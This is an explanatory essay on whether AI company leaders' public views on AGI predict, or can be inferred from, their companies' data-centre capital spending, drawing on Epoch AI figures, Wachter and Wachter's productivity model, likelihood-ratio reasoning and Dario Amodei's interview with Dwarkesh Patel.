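# Do AI company leaders' views on AGI predict what their companies invest?

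## The question, and how a purchase could reveal a belief

The leaders of companies that build and run advanced artificial intelligence disagree in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Some expect it within a few years and call it their company's purpose. Others doubt that it is near, or think it a poor goal. Both groups run companies that spend heavily on data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of four of these companies at $720–740 billion. This raises the questions of whether a leader's views predict what the company spends, and whether an outsider who sees only the spending can work out what the leader expects.

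A leader's stance is what they say in public about AGI, which may differ from what they believe. An AGI-committed leader says they expect AGI within about ten years and calls it the company's aim. An AGI-sceptical leader says they doubt that AGI is near or that it is a useful goal. Compute is computing power, measured in operations, chips, electrical power or money. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mainly data centres and the chips in them.

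AGI is harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. The one given above is close to the wording in the charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Another on the list is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two leaders who expect the same future may therefore take opposite stances on AGI because they define it differently.

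### Who buys chips for whom

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks compute, counts five in the United States in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The chip maker Nvidia has disclosed that its sales are similarly concentrated. By Epoch AI's account, four or five customers make up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

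Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Google and Meta belong to both groups because each has a frontier laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are only frontier developers and own very little of the hardware they use. The table combines the estimates of compute use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with Epoch AI's data on the owners. The unit is the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak computing power.

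| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
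| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

This division of labour makes it harder to compare what leaders say about AGI with what their companies invest. If OpenAI wants more compute, the purchase usually appears as capex at Microsoft or Oracle, whose leaders may think quite differently about AGI. The data centre is a cloud provider's product but probably a model developer's largest input cost, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes. To justify building one, the provider's leader only has to expect that customers will pay to use it.

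Hyperscalers also buy chips for their own use. According to Epoch AI, their chips have three main uses: renting to outside customers, training and running models in their own labs, and improving existing products such as search and advertising. Epoch cannot rank the three by size, so an extra billion dollars of capex at Google may go to a system that chooses advertisements.

Capex also omits some AI spending. Smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, build their own data centres and sell capacity to the hyperscalers under service contracts. A hyperscaler books those payments as operating expense, so they never enter its capex, as Wachter and Wachter (2026) explain in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. By their count, four neoclouds and xAI spent about $38 billion in 2025, on top of $381 billion at the five hyperscalers. Company figures differ in what they include.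 Microsoft counts finance leases (long leases that resemble purchases), Meta adds the principal it repays on such leases, and Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supply. The totals also include warehouses and offices.

Some of the newest purchases are made by neither a hyperscaler nor a developer. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing a report in Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal from October 2026 in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic.

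### From a budget to a working chip

To add compute, a company has to find land and power, put up a building, and buy and install chips and networking equipment. According to Amazon's summary of chief executive Andy Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders, the gap between paying for these things and billing customers for them is 6 to 24 months, depending on the component. Much of the capex planned for 2026 will earn money only in 2027 and 2028. The buildings last 30 years or more, and the chips and servers last five or six.

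Chips start operating within weeks or months of delivery, according to Epoch AI, but buyers commit to them long before they arrive. Amazon's customers had reserved a significant share of its Trainium4 chips about 18 months before general availability, and Broadcom's chips for Anthropic will start arriving in 2027.

Power can take even longer to obtain. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* carries a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that Anthropic took over commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. Reuters could not verify the report. The supplier had ordered the machines about two years before, according to a secondhand account in Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*. The same article puts worldwide gas turbine orders above 100 gigawatts and yearly manufacturing capacity at 60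 to 70 gigawatts. If those figures are roughly right, a new order would wait about a year and a half. Developers therefore contract far ahead. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, citing Fortune, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists agreements lasting one to 20 years, plus reserved capacity that becomes available between 2028 and 2031.

Because of these delays, capex in any one quarter mostly reflects decisions made a year or two earlier, and it depends on deliveries as well as plans. Microsoft, for example, spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 after forecasting $50 billion, but the shortfall did not reflect a loss of faith. The company said that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that its overall spending plan had not changed, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

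The evidence a purchase provides also depends on how long the equipment lasts. A chip that a company pays for in late 2026 should be producing revenue by the end of 2028 and reach the end of its useful life by about 2034. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has no AGI-related reason to buy that chip. Chip purchases can therefore be evidence only about expectations for the next several years, while land, buildings and power connections last longer and could suit a leader who expects AGI much later.

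### What "expecting AGI" can mean

Expecting AGI can mean believing that it is possible, that it will come by a certain date, or that one's own company will profit from it. These beliefs affect a budget very differently.

Believing that AGI is possible has almost no effect, by itself, on what a company buys. A leader can be certain that machines will one day match people at all cognitive work, but if they expect that to take forty years, the belief may not lead them to buy anything now.

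Dates are more relevant, but it matters what the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy. AI researchers typically forecast the first and economists the last, so someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. An investor cares most about deployment, because that is when customers pay. The delays between these stages could be long. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. The delays could also be short, because software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Jassy expects AI to spread quickly, and writes in his letter that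 it appears to be moving ten times faster than electricity did.

Investment also depends on who a leader expects to profit from AGI. A leader who thinks AGI is three years away has little reason to build if they also think competition will pass the gains to customers or a rival will take them. A sceptic who owns data centres can profit by renting them to people who believe AGI is coming. Jassy defended Amazon's plans by pointing to signed customer commitments, including one from OpenAI for over $100 billion, and wrote, "We're not investing approximately $200 billion in capex in 2026 on a hunch." His argument holds even if OpenAI never builds AGI, as long as OpenAI pays what it committed.

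### Prediction and inference

Whether stance predicts spending is the easier question, because leaders' statements and companies' accounts are both on the record, and one can check whether they move together over time. There are few companies to compare, however, and spending plans may shape the statements, since a leader who needs money for chips has a motive to say that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues warn of this circularity, noting that the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest claims about timing. A correlation that arose in this way would still let an outsider predict spending from stance, but it would be weak evidence of what leaders believe.

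Whether spending reveals belief is harder to establish. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or expect from what they choose rather than what they say. The method is appealing when people risk little by what they say. *The biggest bet in history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to the five hyperscalers and treats their $2.5 trillion of commitments as money spent to make AGI happen. The investor who writes as dcahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, argues that only AGI can explain the scale of building at Oracle, Meta and the neocloud CoreWeave. He exempts Microsoft and Amazon, which he sees as pursuing the adoption of existing models. But in Fitzgerald's October 2026 tally, those two companies plan $390 billion of capex for the year, more than half of the total for the four companies Fitzgerald follows. If ordinary adoption can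 explain spending on that scale, then scale alone doesn't show that the other companies are betting on AGI.

A decision to build depends on at least four things: what the leader believes, how large the payoff would be, how much money is available and what rivals are doing. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and pays off only if AGI arrives in time. A leader who gives AGI a 50% chance and expects a payoff of $250 billion values the project at $125 billion, and so does a leader who gives it a 5% chance but expects $2.5 trillion. Both would build, so the decision alone doesn't show which belief a leader holds. If ordinary customers would pay $110 billion to use the data centre whether or not AGI arrived, even a leader who gives AGI no chance would build it.

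That last case is plausible. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told investors in July 2026 that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either. Anthropic is a more telling example, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Yet The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the company's rush for compute to unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Even if Amodei sincerely believes his forecast, the contracts would be weak evidence of that belief.

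Belief and payoff get tangled in formal models too. Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference explicitly, in a model where firms must choose how much capital to install before they know whether AI productivity will jump. Let *p* be the probability of a jump, *ξ* its size (productivity rises by a factor of e^ξ) and *α* the share of capital in production. The prospect of a jump affects the best level of capital only through one quantity:

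Ω = (1 − p) + p · e^((1−α)ξ)

If the exponential term is 1.6 and the probability is 0.5, Ω is 1.3. If the term is 4 and the probability is 0.1, Ω is again 1.3, and the firm installs exactly the same amount. Investment data alone can't distinguish these cases, so the paper needs other inputs to get numbers out of the model. It treats one jump as having already happened and assumes that the last dollar invested just breaks even, which gives a rise in AI productivity by a factor of about 2.7. It then sets the chance of a further jump at 50% a year for two years to represent maximal uncertainty. That 50% is an assumption about belief, not an estimate from capex. The longer-run probability comes from stock prices.

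Differences in funding and competition also make it harder to infer a leader's beliefs from a purchase. Five hyperscalers spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, and only Microsoft covered its share from operating cash. Two leaders with identical expectations will build different amounts if one has to borrow and the other does not, and a leader who fears being overtaken may build more than his own forecast would justify. Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* (2025) found companies justifying the same data centres as a way to train models on the path to AGI, serve customers, and counter China. One observed choice cannot determine four unknowns, and even beginning to separate them takes several choices made under conditions that differ in a known way.

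### The likelihood ratio

A purchase can still be evidence of a belief, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of the purchase if the person holds the belief, divided by its probability if the person does not. Multiplying the prior odds that the person holds the belief by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In a made-up example, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's leader expects AGI soon, and the company then doubles its capex. If leaders who expect AGI soon have a 90% chance of doubling capex, three times the sceptics' 30%, then among 100 such leaders, 27 of the 30 believers and 21 of the 70 sceptics would double it. The chance that this leader is a believer therefore rises to 27 in 48, or about 56%.

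Now suppose sceptics would double the budget with probability 0.75, perhaps because customers are queuing for capacity. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the chance rises only to about 34%. The company has spent the same sum and only the sceptics' behaviour has changed, so one can infer very little about belief from the size of a budget without knowing what a sceptic would have spent in the same position.

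An observer can learn more when a company holds back than when it doubles. With the same invented numbers, a believer fails to double with probability 0.1 and a sceptic with probability 0.25. Holding back would therefore lower the observer's 30% to about 15%, a much larger change than the four points that doubling added.

Because lead times are long, eight quarters of rising capex may reflect only one or two decisions made years earlier. In that case, the ratio of 1.2 should be applied once per decision, which raises a probability of 30% to 34% for one decision or 38% for two. Applying it once per quarter would multiply the odds by 4.3 and wrongly raise the probability to about 65%.

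## The view that the spending shows leaders expect transformative AI

The simplest reading of the data-centre boom is that companies would not spend this much unless their leaders expected AI to transform the economy. On this view, the spending is strong evidence of that expectation because a leader who expected only ordinary growth would almost never approve such budgets.

Sarma and colleagues describe large technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast, which they call the "market weight signal". They treat it separately from surveys, prediction markets and models of compute growth, which try to estimate a date for AGI directly. A company loses money if it builds data centres nobody needs, whereas forecasters lose little if they are wrong about AGI. Far less money was at risk in earlier AI booms. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received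 roughly $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues put current spending at more than $300 billion a year, about 600 times Cyc's total for the decade.

Companies are buying short-lived chips with money they have not yet earned, which adds to the case. In their most recent quarter, the five hyperscalers spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS. They issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian news site LaC News24 (*Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

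### How fast the spending has grown

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan Wachter compiled yearly capex figures and forecasts for the five companies from 2022 to 2027. Their working paper appeared in June 2026 and has not gone through peer review. The table compares the paper's totals with the American economy.

| Year | Capex of the five companies | Change on the year before | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
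|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | – | – |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide investment with the US economy alone. For two years the companies spent about $150 billion a year on cloud computing, warehouses, offices and some early AI. In 2024 the total began to grow by half or more each year. The 2026 forecast is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment, which was about 1.5% of GDP.

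Only the figures up to 2025 are actual spending. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter used the companies' own forecasts, except for Microsoft, whose spending they extrapolated from quarterly accounts and analysts' estimates. Those forecasts have since gone up. The German stock-market site aktiencheck lists $92.5 billion for Oracle's fiscal year to May 2027 (*Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, 2026). Adding the $720–740 billion that Fitzgerald counted for the other four companies gives $812–832 billion, although the periods do not quite match.

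No company had given formal guidance for 2027 when the paper came out, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from contracts, leases and revenue forecasts. Their figure for Amazon rests partly on agreements under which OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own chips and Anthropic up to five. For Microsoft, they cite data-centre leases that had not yet begun, which grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America estimates hyperscaler capex in 2027 at up to $1,163 billion, so Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion is not an outlier.

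The figures for 2026 and 2027 make up three quarters of the four-year total on which the paper's main result depends. Most of the spending that is supposed to reveal leaders' beliefs was therefore still planned when the paper appeared, and a company can cut back a plan more easily than it can undo a purchase. The 2027 estimate is also based on contracts, and a leader who builds to fill a signed order has to trust the customer but doesn't have to expect AGI.

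### From investment to a productivity jump

Wachter and Wachter turn the spending into a statement about belief by asking how productive AI equipment would have to be for the spending to make sense. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α

where *K* is the sector's capital, *z* its productivity and *α* the share of capital in production, which they set at one third.

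A company in this model buys AI equipment until the last dollar spent just breaks even. Holding a dollar of this equipment for a year costs the 15% return that investors require plus the 25% of its value that the equipment loses. Wachter and Wachter call the break-even assumption conservative, because a company that expected a profit even on its last dollar would have to believe in a still larger rise in productivity.

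Under the break-even condition, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If AI equipment becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much of it. As long as the return investors demand stays the same, an outsider can estimate the rise in productivity from the rise in capital, without knowing what that return is.

The next step is to work out how much capital the companies had before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that was wearing out. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year, the stock was worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies spend 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion. With *K₀* for the starting capital, *I* for the four-year investment, *δ* for the yearly loss of value and *x* for the factor by which productivity rises, the model gives

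I = K₀ · (δ + x − 1 + 3δx)

The first *δ* pays for a year's wear on the old stock. The term *x* − 1 pays for the expansion, which the model places entirely in the first year, and 3*δx* pays for three years' wear on the enlarged stock. Solving for *x* gives

x = (I/K₀ + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

At this value the capital stock grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion. The expansion costs about $1,050 billion, and the other $1,400 billion replaces equipment that wears out along the way. More than half of the spending therefore doesn't add to the capital stock, which is one reason why spending almost four times the starting capital implies that productivity rises by a factor of only 2.7.

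The result is sensitive to how long the equipment lasts. If data-centre buildings last 20 years and the hardware in them lasts five, the average loss of value falls to 15% a year, and the formula gives 2.22. Wachter and Wachter report this figure but keep 2.69 as their main estimate. The result depends less on the 2027 forecast, since the formula would still give about 2.4 if the companies repeated their 2026 spending in 2027.

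The factor of 2.7 applies only to AI capital, as Jessica Wachter stressed in a conference call published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). She thought people on the social network X had partly misunderstood the paper on this point. She said it is not unusual for a listed American company to triple its productivity, although it would be unusual for many large companies to do so at once.

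### What the equipment has to earn

The LessWrong essay that treats the hyperscalers' commitments as a bet on AGI uses inputs from Wachter and Wachter to calculate how much profit the companies need each year. It starts with the equipment that would still be useful when the four years of buying end, worth about $1.67 trillion. That equipment loses about $420 billion of value a year, and investors who require a 15% return expect about $250 billion more. The companies therefore need about $667 billion a year in profit before depreciation.

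The essay's author then considers who could pay that much. American software engineers cost their employers up to $450 billion a year. The author assumes that AI sellers can keep a third of what their customers save, so replacing all of those engineers would bring in at most $150 billion. The author therefore considers all the work in the United States that AI could assist with, which accounts for $8.46 trillion in wages, or 59% of the national wage bill. The required $667 billion is about 8% of those wages. If sellers again keep a third of the savings, the total savings must be $2 trillion, equivalent to a 24% rise in productivity across all those workers. The author concludes that the hyperscalers "really believe in AGI soon" and that their finance departments must have been persuaded too.

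The calculation does not show that leaders expect transformative AI. A tool that makes office workers 24% more productive is far from AGI, because it still needs the workers. The $2 trillion in the calculation is about 6% of American GDP. A leader could expect gains of that size from better versions of existing products and still think AGI is decades away.

Some of the essay's other choices make the bill look larger than it is. The $1.67 trillion matches the entire capital stock in Wachter and Wachter's model, including the $620 billion in place before the boom. Much of that older capital served shops, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If its replacements still pay for themselves, the AI boom has to cover only the additional $1.05 trillion. The yearly bill then falls to about $420 billion and the productivity gain to about 15%. The essay also compares the whole bill with American wages,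 although the companies also sell abroad. It does test a lower required return and slower wear, which reduce the bill to $480–500 billion.

The spending would imply a larger effect from AI, however, if sellers kept only a small share of the savings. The essay cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If sellers of AI could keep a tenth, their customers would have to save $6.7 trillion a year, or about a fifth of American GDP, which would be far closer to transformative AI. The same purchase can therefore imply either a modest or a radical view of AI, depending on the share of the gains the buyer expects to keep, and the accounts do not record what share a leader expected.

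The investor David Cahn argued in 2025 that nothing short of AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. Companies were then discussing data centres with a total demand of 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought the probability of AGI implied by capital spending was diverging from the probability implied by scientific reasoning, since companies were building more while well-known researchers were sounding more cautious about when AGI would arrive.

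Cahn's argument about the size of the plans is much more persuasive if a gigawatt costs $40 billion than if it costs $12.5 billion. Wachter and Wachter use the lower figure, and their model reaches 141 gigawatts after 2030 even if AI productivity makes no further jump by then. At that cost, 100 gigawatts would not require anything close to AGI. But they also cite the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who calculates costs as high as $40 billion. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion, more than twice the capital that the model supports without another jump, and 250 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion.

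His evidence on demand is now dated. He compared the building plans with yearly revenue of a little over $12 billion for ChatGPT and $5 billion for Anthropic. By March 2026, Microsoft's AI business alone was bringing in $37 billion a year, according to Wachter and Wachter, so ordinary adoption can justify more building than it could in 2025. His argument also concerns proposals, which are easy to announce. Capex alone also cannot yield the probability of AGI that he imagined, as the example of the $100 billion data centre showed.

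### A jump in the past or in the future

Wachter and Wachter model the companies' spending since 2024 as a response to a 2.7-fold jump in productivity that came before then. They do not infer from the spending that leaders expect AGI. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the firms are playing "catch up for productivity boom that's essentially already occurred". Windfall Trust's newsletter item on the paper is titled *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, which suggests instead that the boom follows the spending.

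The model does include later jumps, but the 50% yearly chance of one, which Jessica Wachter described as a coin flip, is an assumption. Wachter and Wachter apply it only to 2028 and 2029; the chance is close to zero before then and about 4% afterwards. Because the spending they analyse is from 2024–2027, the 50% has no effect on the 2.7 figure, and the model would have fitted those budgets exactly as well with a 5% chance. The spending data therefore do not yield a probability of AGI, or even of one more jump.

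Two coin flips produce the scenarios in the next table, which uses Wachter and Wachter's names for them. Each further jump is as large as the first.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The spending through 2027 supports only the moderate scenario, in which AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. Jessica Wachter compared that yearly effect with that of the information technology boom of the 1990s. She mentioned the Industrial Revolution and the Asian growth miracles only when discussing further jumps. An effect on the scale of the 1990s boom is large, but well short of what this debate means by transformative AI. Even someone who takes the budgets at face value and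 accepts every assumption in the model need not suppose that leaders expect more than that.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems that think faster than people. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. The AI sector in their model produces $2.34 trillion after the first jump, so it would have to grow another 22-fold to match Amodei's description. That would take about three more jumps, since each multiplies output by 2.7 and 2.7 cubed is about 20. On this interpretation, the paper's most extreme scenario, the singularity, includes only two of those three jumps, and the spending supports none of them.

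A defender of the belief view can reply that the timing in the model is artificial. Wachter and Wachter agree, calling it unrealistic that companies in 2025 would not anticipate a change in the odds in 2028. They accept that if leaders did anticipate it, some of the recent spending reflects hopes for the future. In that case, the jump that has already happened was smaller than 2.7.

Their equation for the best capital stock supports this reply by showing that companies with very different expectations can want the same capital. With *α* at one third, the capital a company wants is proportional to its current productivity times Ω^1.5, where Ω is the quantity from the previous section that combines the probability and size of the next jump. A company that has seen productivity rise 2.7-fold and expects no further rise wants 2.7 times its old capital. So does a company that has seen a rise of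 only 1.64-fold but gives a further 2.7-fold jump a 42% chance in the coming year. A company that has seen no rise but gives a tenfold jump a 26% chance also wants about 2.7 times its old capital. The third company's leader holds something like the belief that the LessWrong author attributes to the hyperscalers, while the first company's leader expects no further jump.

Earnings could help distinguish such leaders. In the model, a jump that has already happened immediately raises the output of existing equipment by 93%, while a jump that a leader only expects does not raise it yet. Jessica Wachter said that the companies' earnings would therefore have to rise by roughly as much as their productivity to justify the investment. Yet the paper's conclusion describes the boom as "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". This counts against the claim that the companies are only catching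 up and makes it more plausible that they are building for the future. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model compresses a gradual process into one instant and Wachter and Wachter do not intend its dates literally.

### Mistakes, over-investment and caution

Wachter and Wachter warn that their method finds the productivity jump managers believe has occurred but cannot show that the managers are right. The investment may reflect a bubble. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers then needed, and if AI's benefits prove illusory, customers will not pay for the new data centres either. Wachter and Wachter write in their conclusion that if the boom does not materialise, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. In the conference call, Jessica Wachter said that companies may be over-investing again, but she warned against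 drawing too strong a lesson from fibre-optic cable, since the cables are now in full use and investing too little is also a mistake.

A bubble of this kind would discredit the leaders' judgement, but their spending would still be evidence of what they believe. Leaders who buy too many chips because they sincerely overestimate AI are acting on that belief.

Rivalry weakens the inference more, because it can lead companies to over-invest. Wachter and Wachter note that in a winner-take-all race, companies may invest as if they will win market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Suppose five companies each expect to win 40% of the same market. Together they build enough for two such markets, and an observer who adds up their capacity will conclude that leaders expect a market twice as large as any of them does. To limit this problem, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for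 each company as if it alone would survive, and every one still needs productivity to at least double. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to double counting, but the separate calculations still assume that each company invests for profit and not out of fear.

Sarma and colleagues cite competition as one reason for caution about the market weight signal. A company may spend because it would be catastrophic for a rival to reach transformative AI first, even if its leaders have not concluded that such AI is near. They also note that a few hyperscalers hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it. A company with large profits and no better investment needs less confidence in transformative AI to build data centres than one that must give up good alternatives. This argument is somewhat weaker now that most of the hyperscalers spend more than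 their operations bring in, because they have to borrow to invest rather than use spare cash.

They also caution that, because of the circularity described in the previous section, a company's bold forecasts and large budgets are not independent evidence for each other. They write that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta invest in expectation of transformative capabilities, but the company statements they quote come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose forecasts don't show what the leaders who approve the hyperscalers' budgets believe.

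Another participant in the conference call suggested that companies might expect the government to rescue them if the investment fails. A leader who counts on a rescue needs less confidence in AI to approve the same budget. Jessica Wachter replied that the model does not include the possibility of a rescue.

Other omissions would make the estimate too low. Managers may invest less than their beliefs warrant because they dislike risk or prefer the status quo. Companies with market power may hold back capacity to protect their prices. Wachter and Wachter point out that in either case, the leaders behind today's budgets would believe in a larger jump than 2.7.

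## The view that believers would spend far more

On this view, even budgets that would be enormous for an ordinary business are small compared with the value of AGI. A company that expects machines to soon do most cognitive work, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, should buy nearly every chip it can get. Leaders who spend less than that, the argument goes, must be less convinced AGI is coming soon than they say.

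In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that Anthropic seemed to be buying compute like someone who thinks AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Anthropic had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and be able to use the same computer interfaces as office workers. Yet Amodei had recently stressed that Anthropic was buying compute more cautiously than its competitors. Patel said he would happily pay $5 trillion for the compute to run a real "country of geniuses". He put human wages at about $50 trillion a year and argued that even on Amodei's slowest timeline, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. That is about 14 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in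 2026.

Whether he is right depends on how often a sincere believer would hold back.

### The best budget for a whole economy

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, gives the argument a formal basis. It calculates how much an economy should invest in AI as AI gradually takes over human work. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research, and the research makes hardware and algorithms more efficient. The model combines these into one quantity, effective compute. Using more of it for training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and using more to run finished models adds "digital workers" for those tasks. Their work raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the increase in AI.

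An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in AI, other capital and research, aiming to maximise the present value of all future consumption. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to use the machines. If AI can do every task, compute adds workers as well as machines, so this limit is much weaker. A planner who expects full automation therefore has a strong reason to give up consumption now to reach it sooner.

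Patel's wage figure allows a rough estimate of the sums involved. If full automation added work worth only a tenth of today's wages, achieving it a year earlier would be worth $5 trillion to the world, almost seven times the four companies' planned capex for 2026.

The optimal budget in GATE depends on inputs that users choose, including how much effective compute full automation requires. Someone who thinks the requirement is low will get a much larger budget than someone who thinks it is high. Users can therefore calculate the level of investment that a belief about AI implies, but the result will be unreliable if the belief is wrong.

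The budget is also for society as a whole, whereas a company counts only its own share of the gains. A company that could keep a tenth of the $5 trillion would value the extra year at $500 billion, which is less than the four companies already plan to spend. The planner also faces no creditors or rivals. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets are structured.

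In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Epoch AI offers an optional extension in which investors are uncertain and learn over time, and it expects uncertainty to reduce investment. Another extension covers companies that invest too little in research because others share the benefits. The model includes energy limits and the cost of expanding quickly, so the planner cannot build everything at once. But it leaves out shortages of training data and treats the set of human tasks as fixed. Any of these simplifications could explain the gap between a GATE budget and a real one, so the gap alone is not a measure of disbelief.

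### Why Amodei would not buy $1 trillion of compute

Amodei stood by his forecast when he answered Patel. He gave a 90% chance that a country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He attributed the remaining doubt partly to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and partly to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take only one to three years.

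Amodei was less sure how quickly customers would pay for the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow it by one or two years, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. Large companies need legal and security approval before they adopt even an easy tool. An AI system might invent a cure quickly, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and get it past regulators. Even so, he found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions before 2030.

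The delay matters because a developer has to reserve data centres one or two years before it uses them. Amodei's example starts from Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. Annualised revenue extends the current pace of sales over a year, so a growing company's figure is higher than its recorded revenue. Anthropic's recorded revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue had still grown roughly tenfold a year, rising to about nine times the previous year's figure in 2024 and about 12 times in 2025.

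If that growth continued for two more years, Anthropic could pay for $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. Amodei assumed a five-year commitment, or $5 trillion in total. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic signed that contract and growth turned out differently.

| Growth from $10 billion | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
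|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Slightly below tenfold | About $90 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. That is probably too strong. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This would cover a yearly shortfall of $200 billion for about eight months, and a company whose revenue had just grown almost ninefold could probably borrow more. But the shortfalls in the lower rows of the table would be much harder to survive. A company that owes $1 trillion a year and earns $100 billion would need more money than any lender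 could offer, even though its forecast was wrong by only a year.

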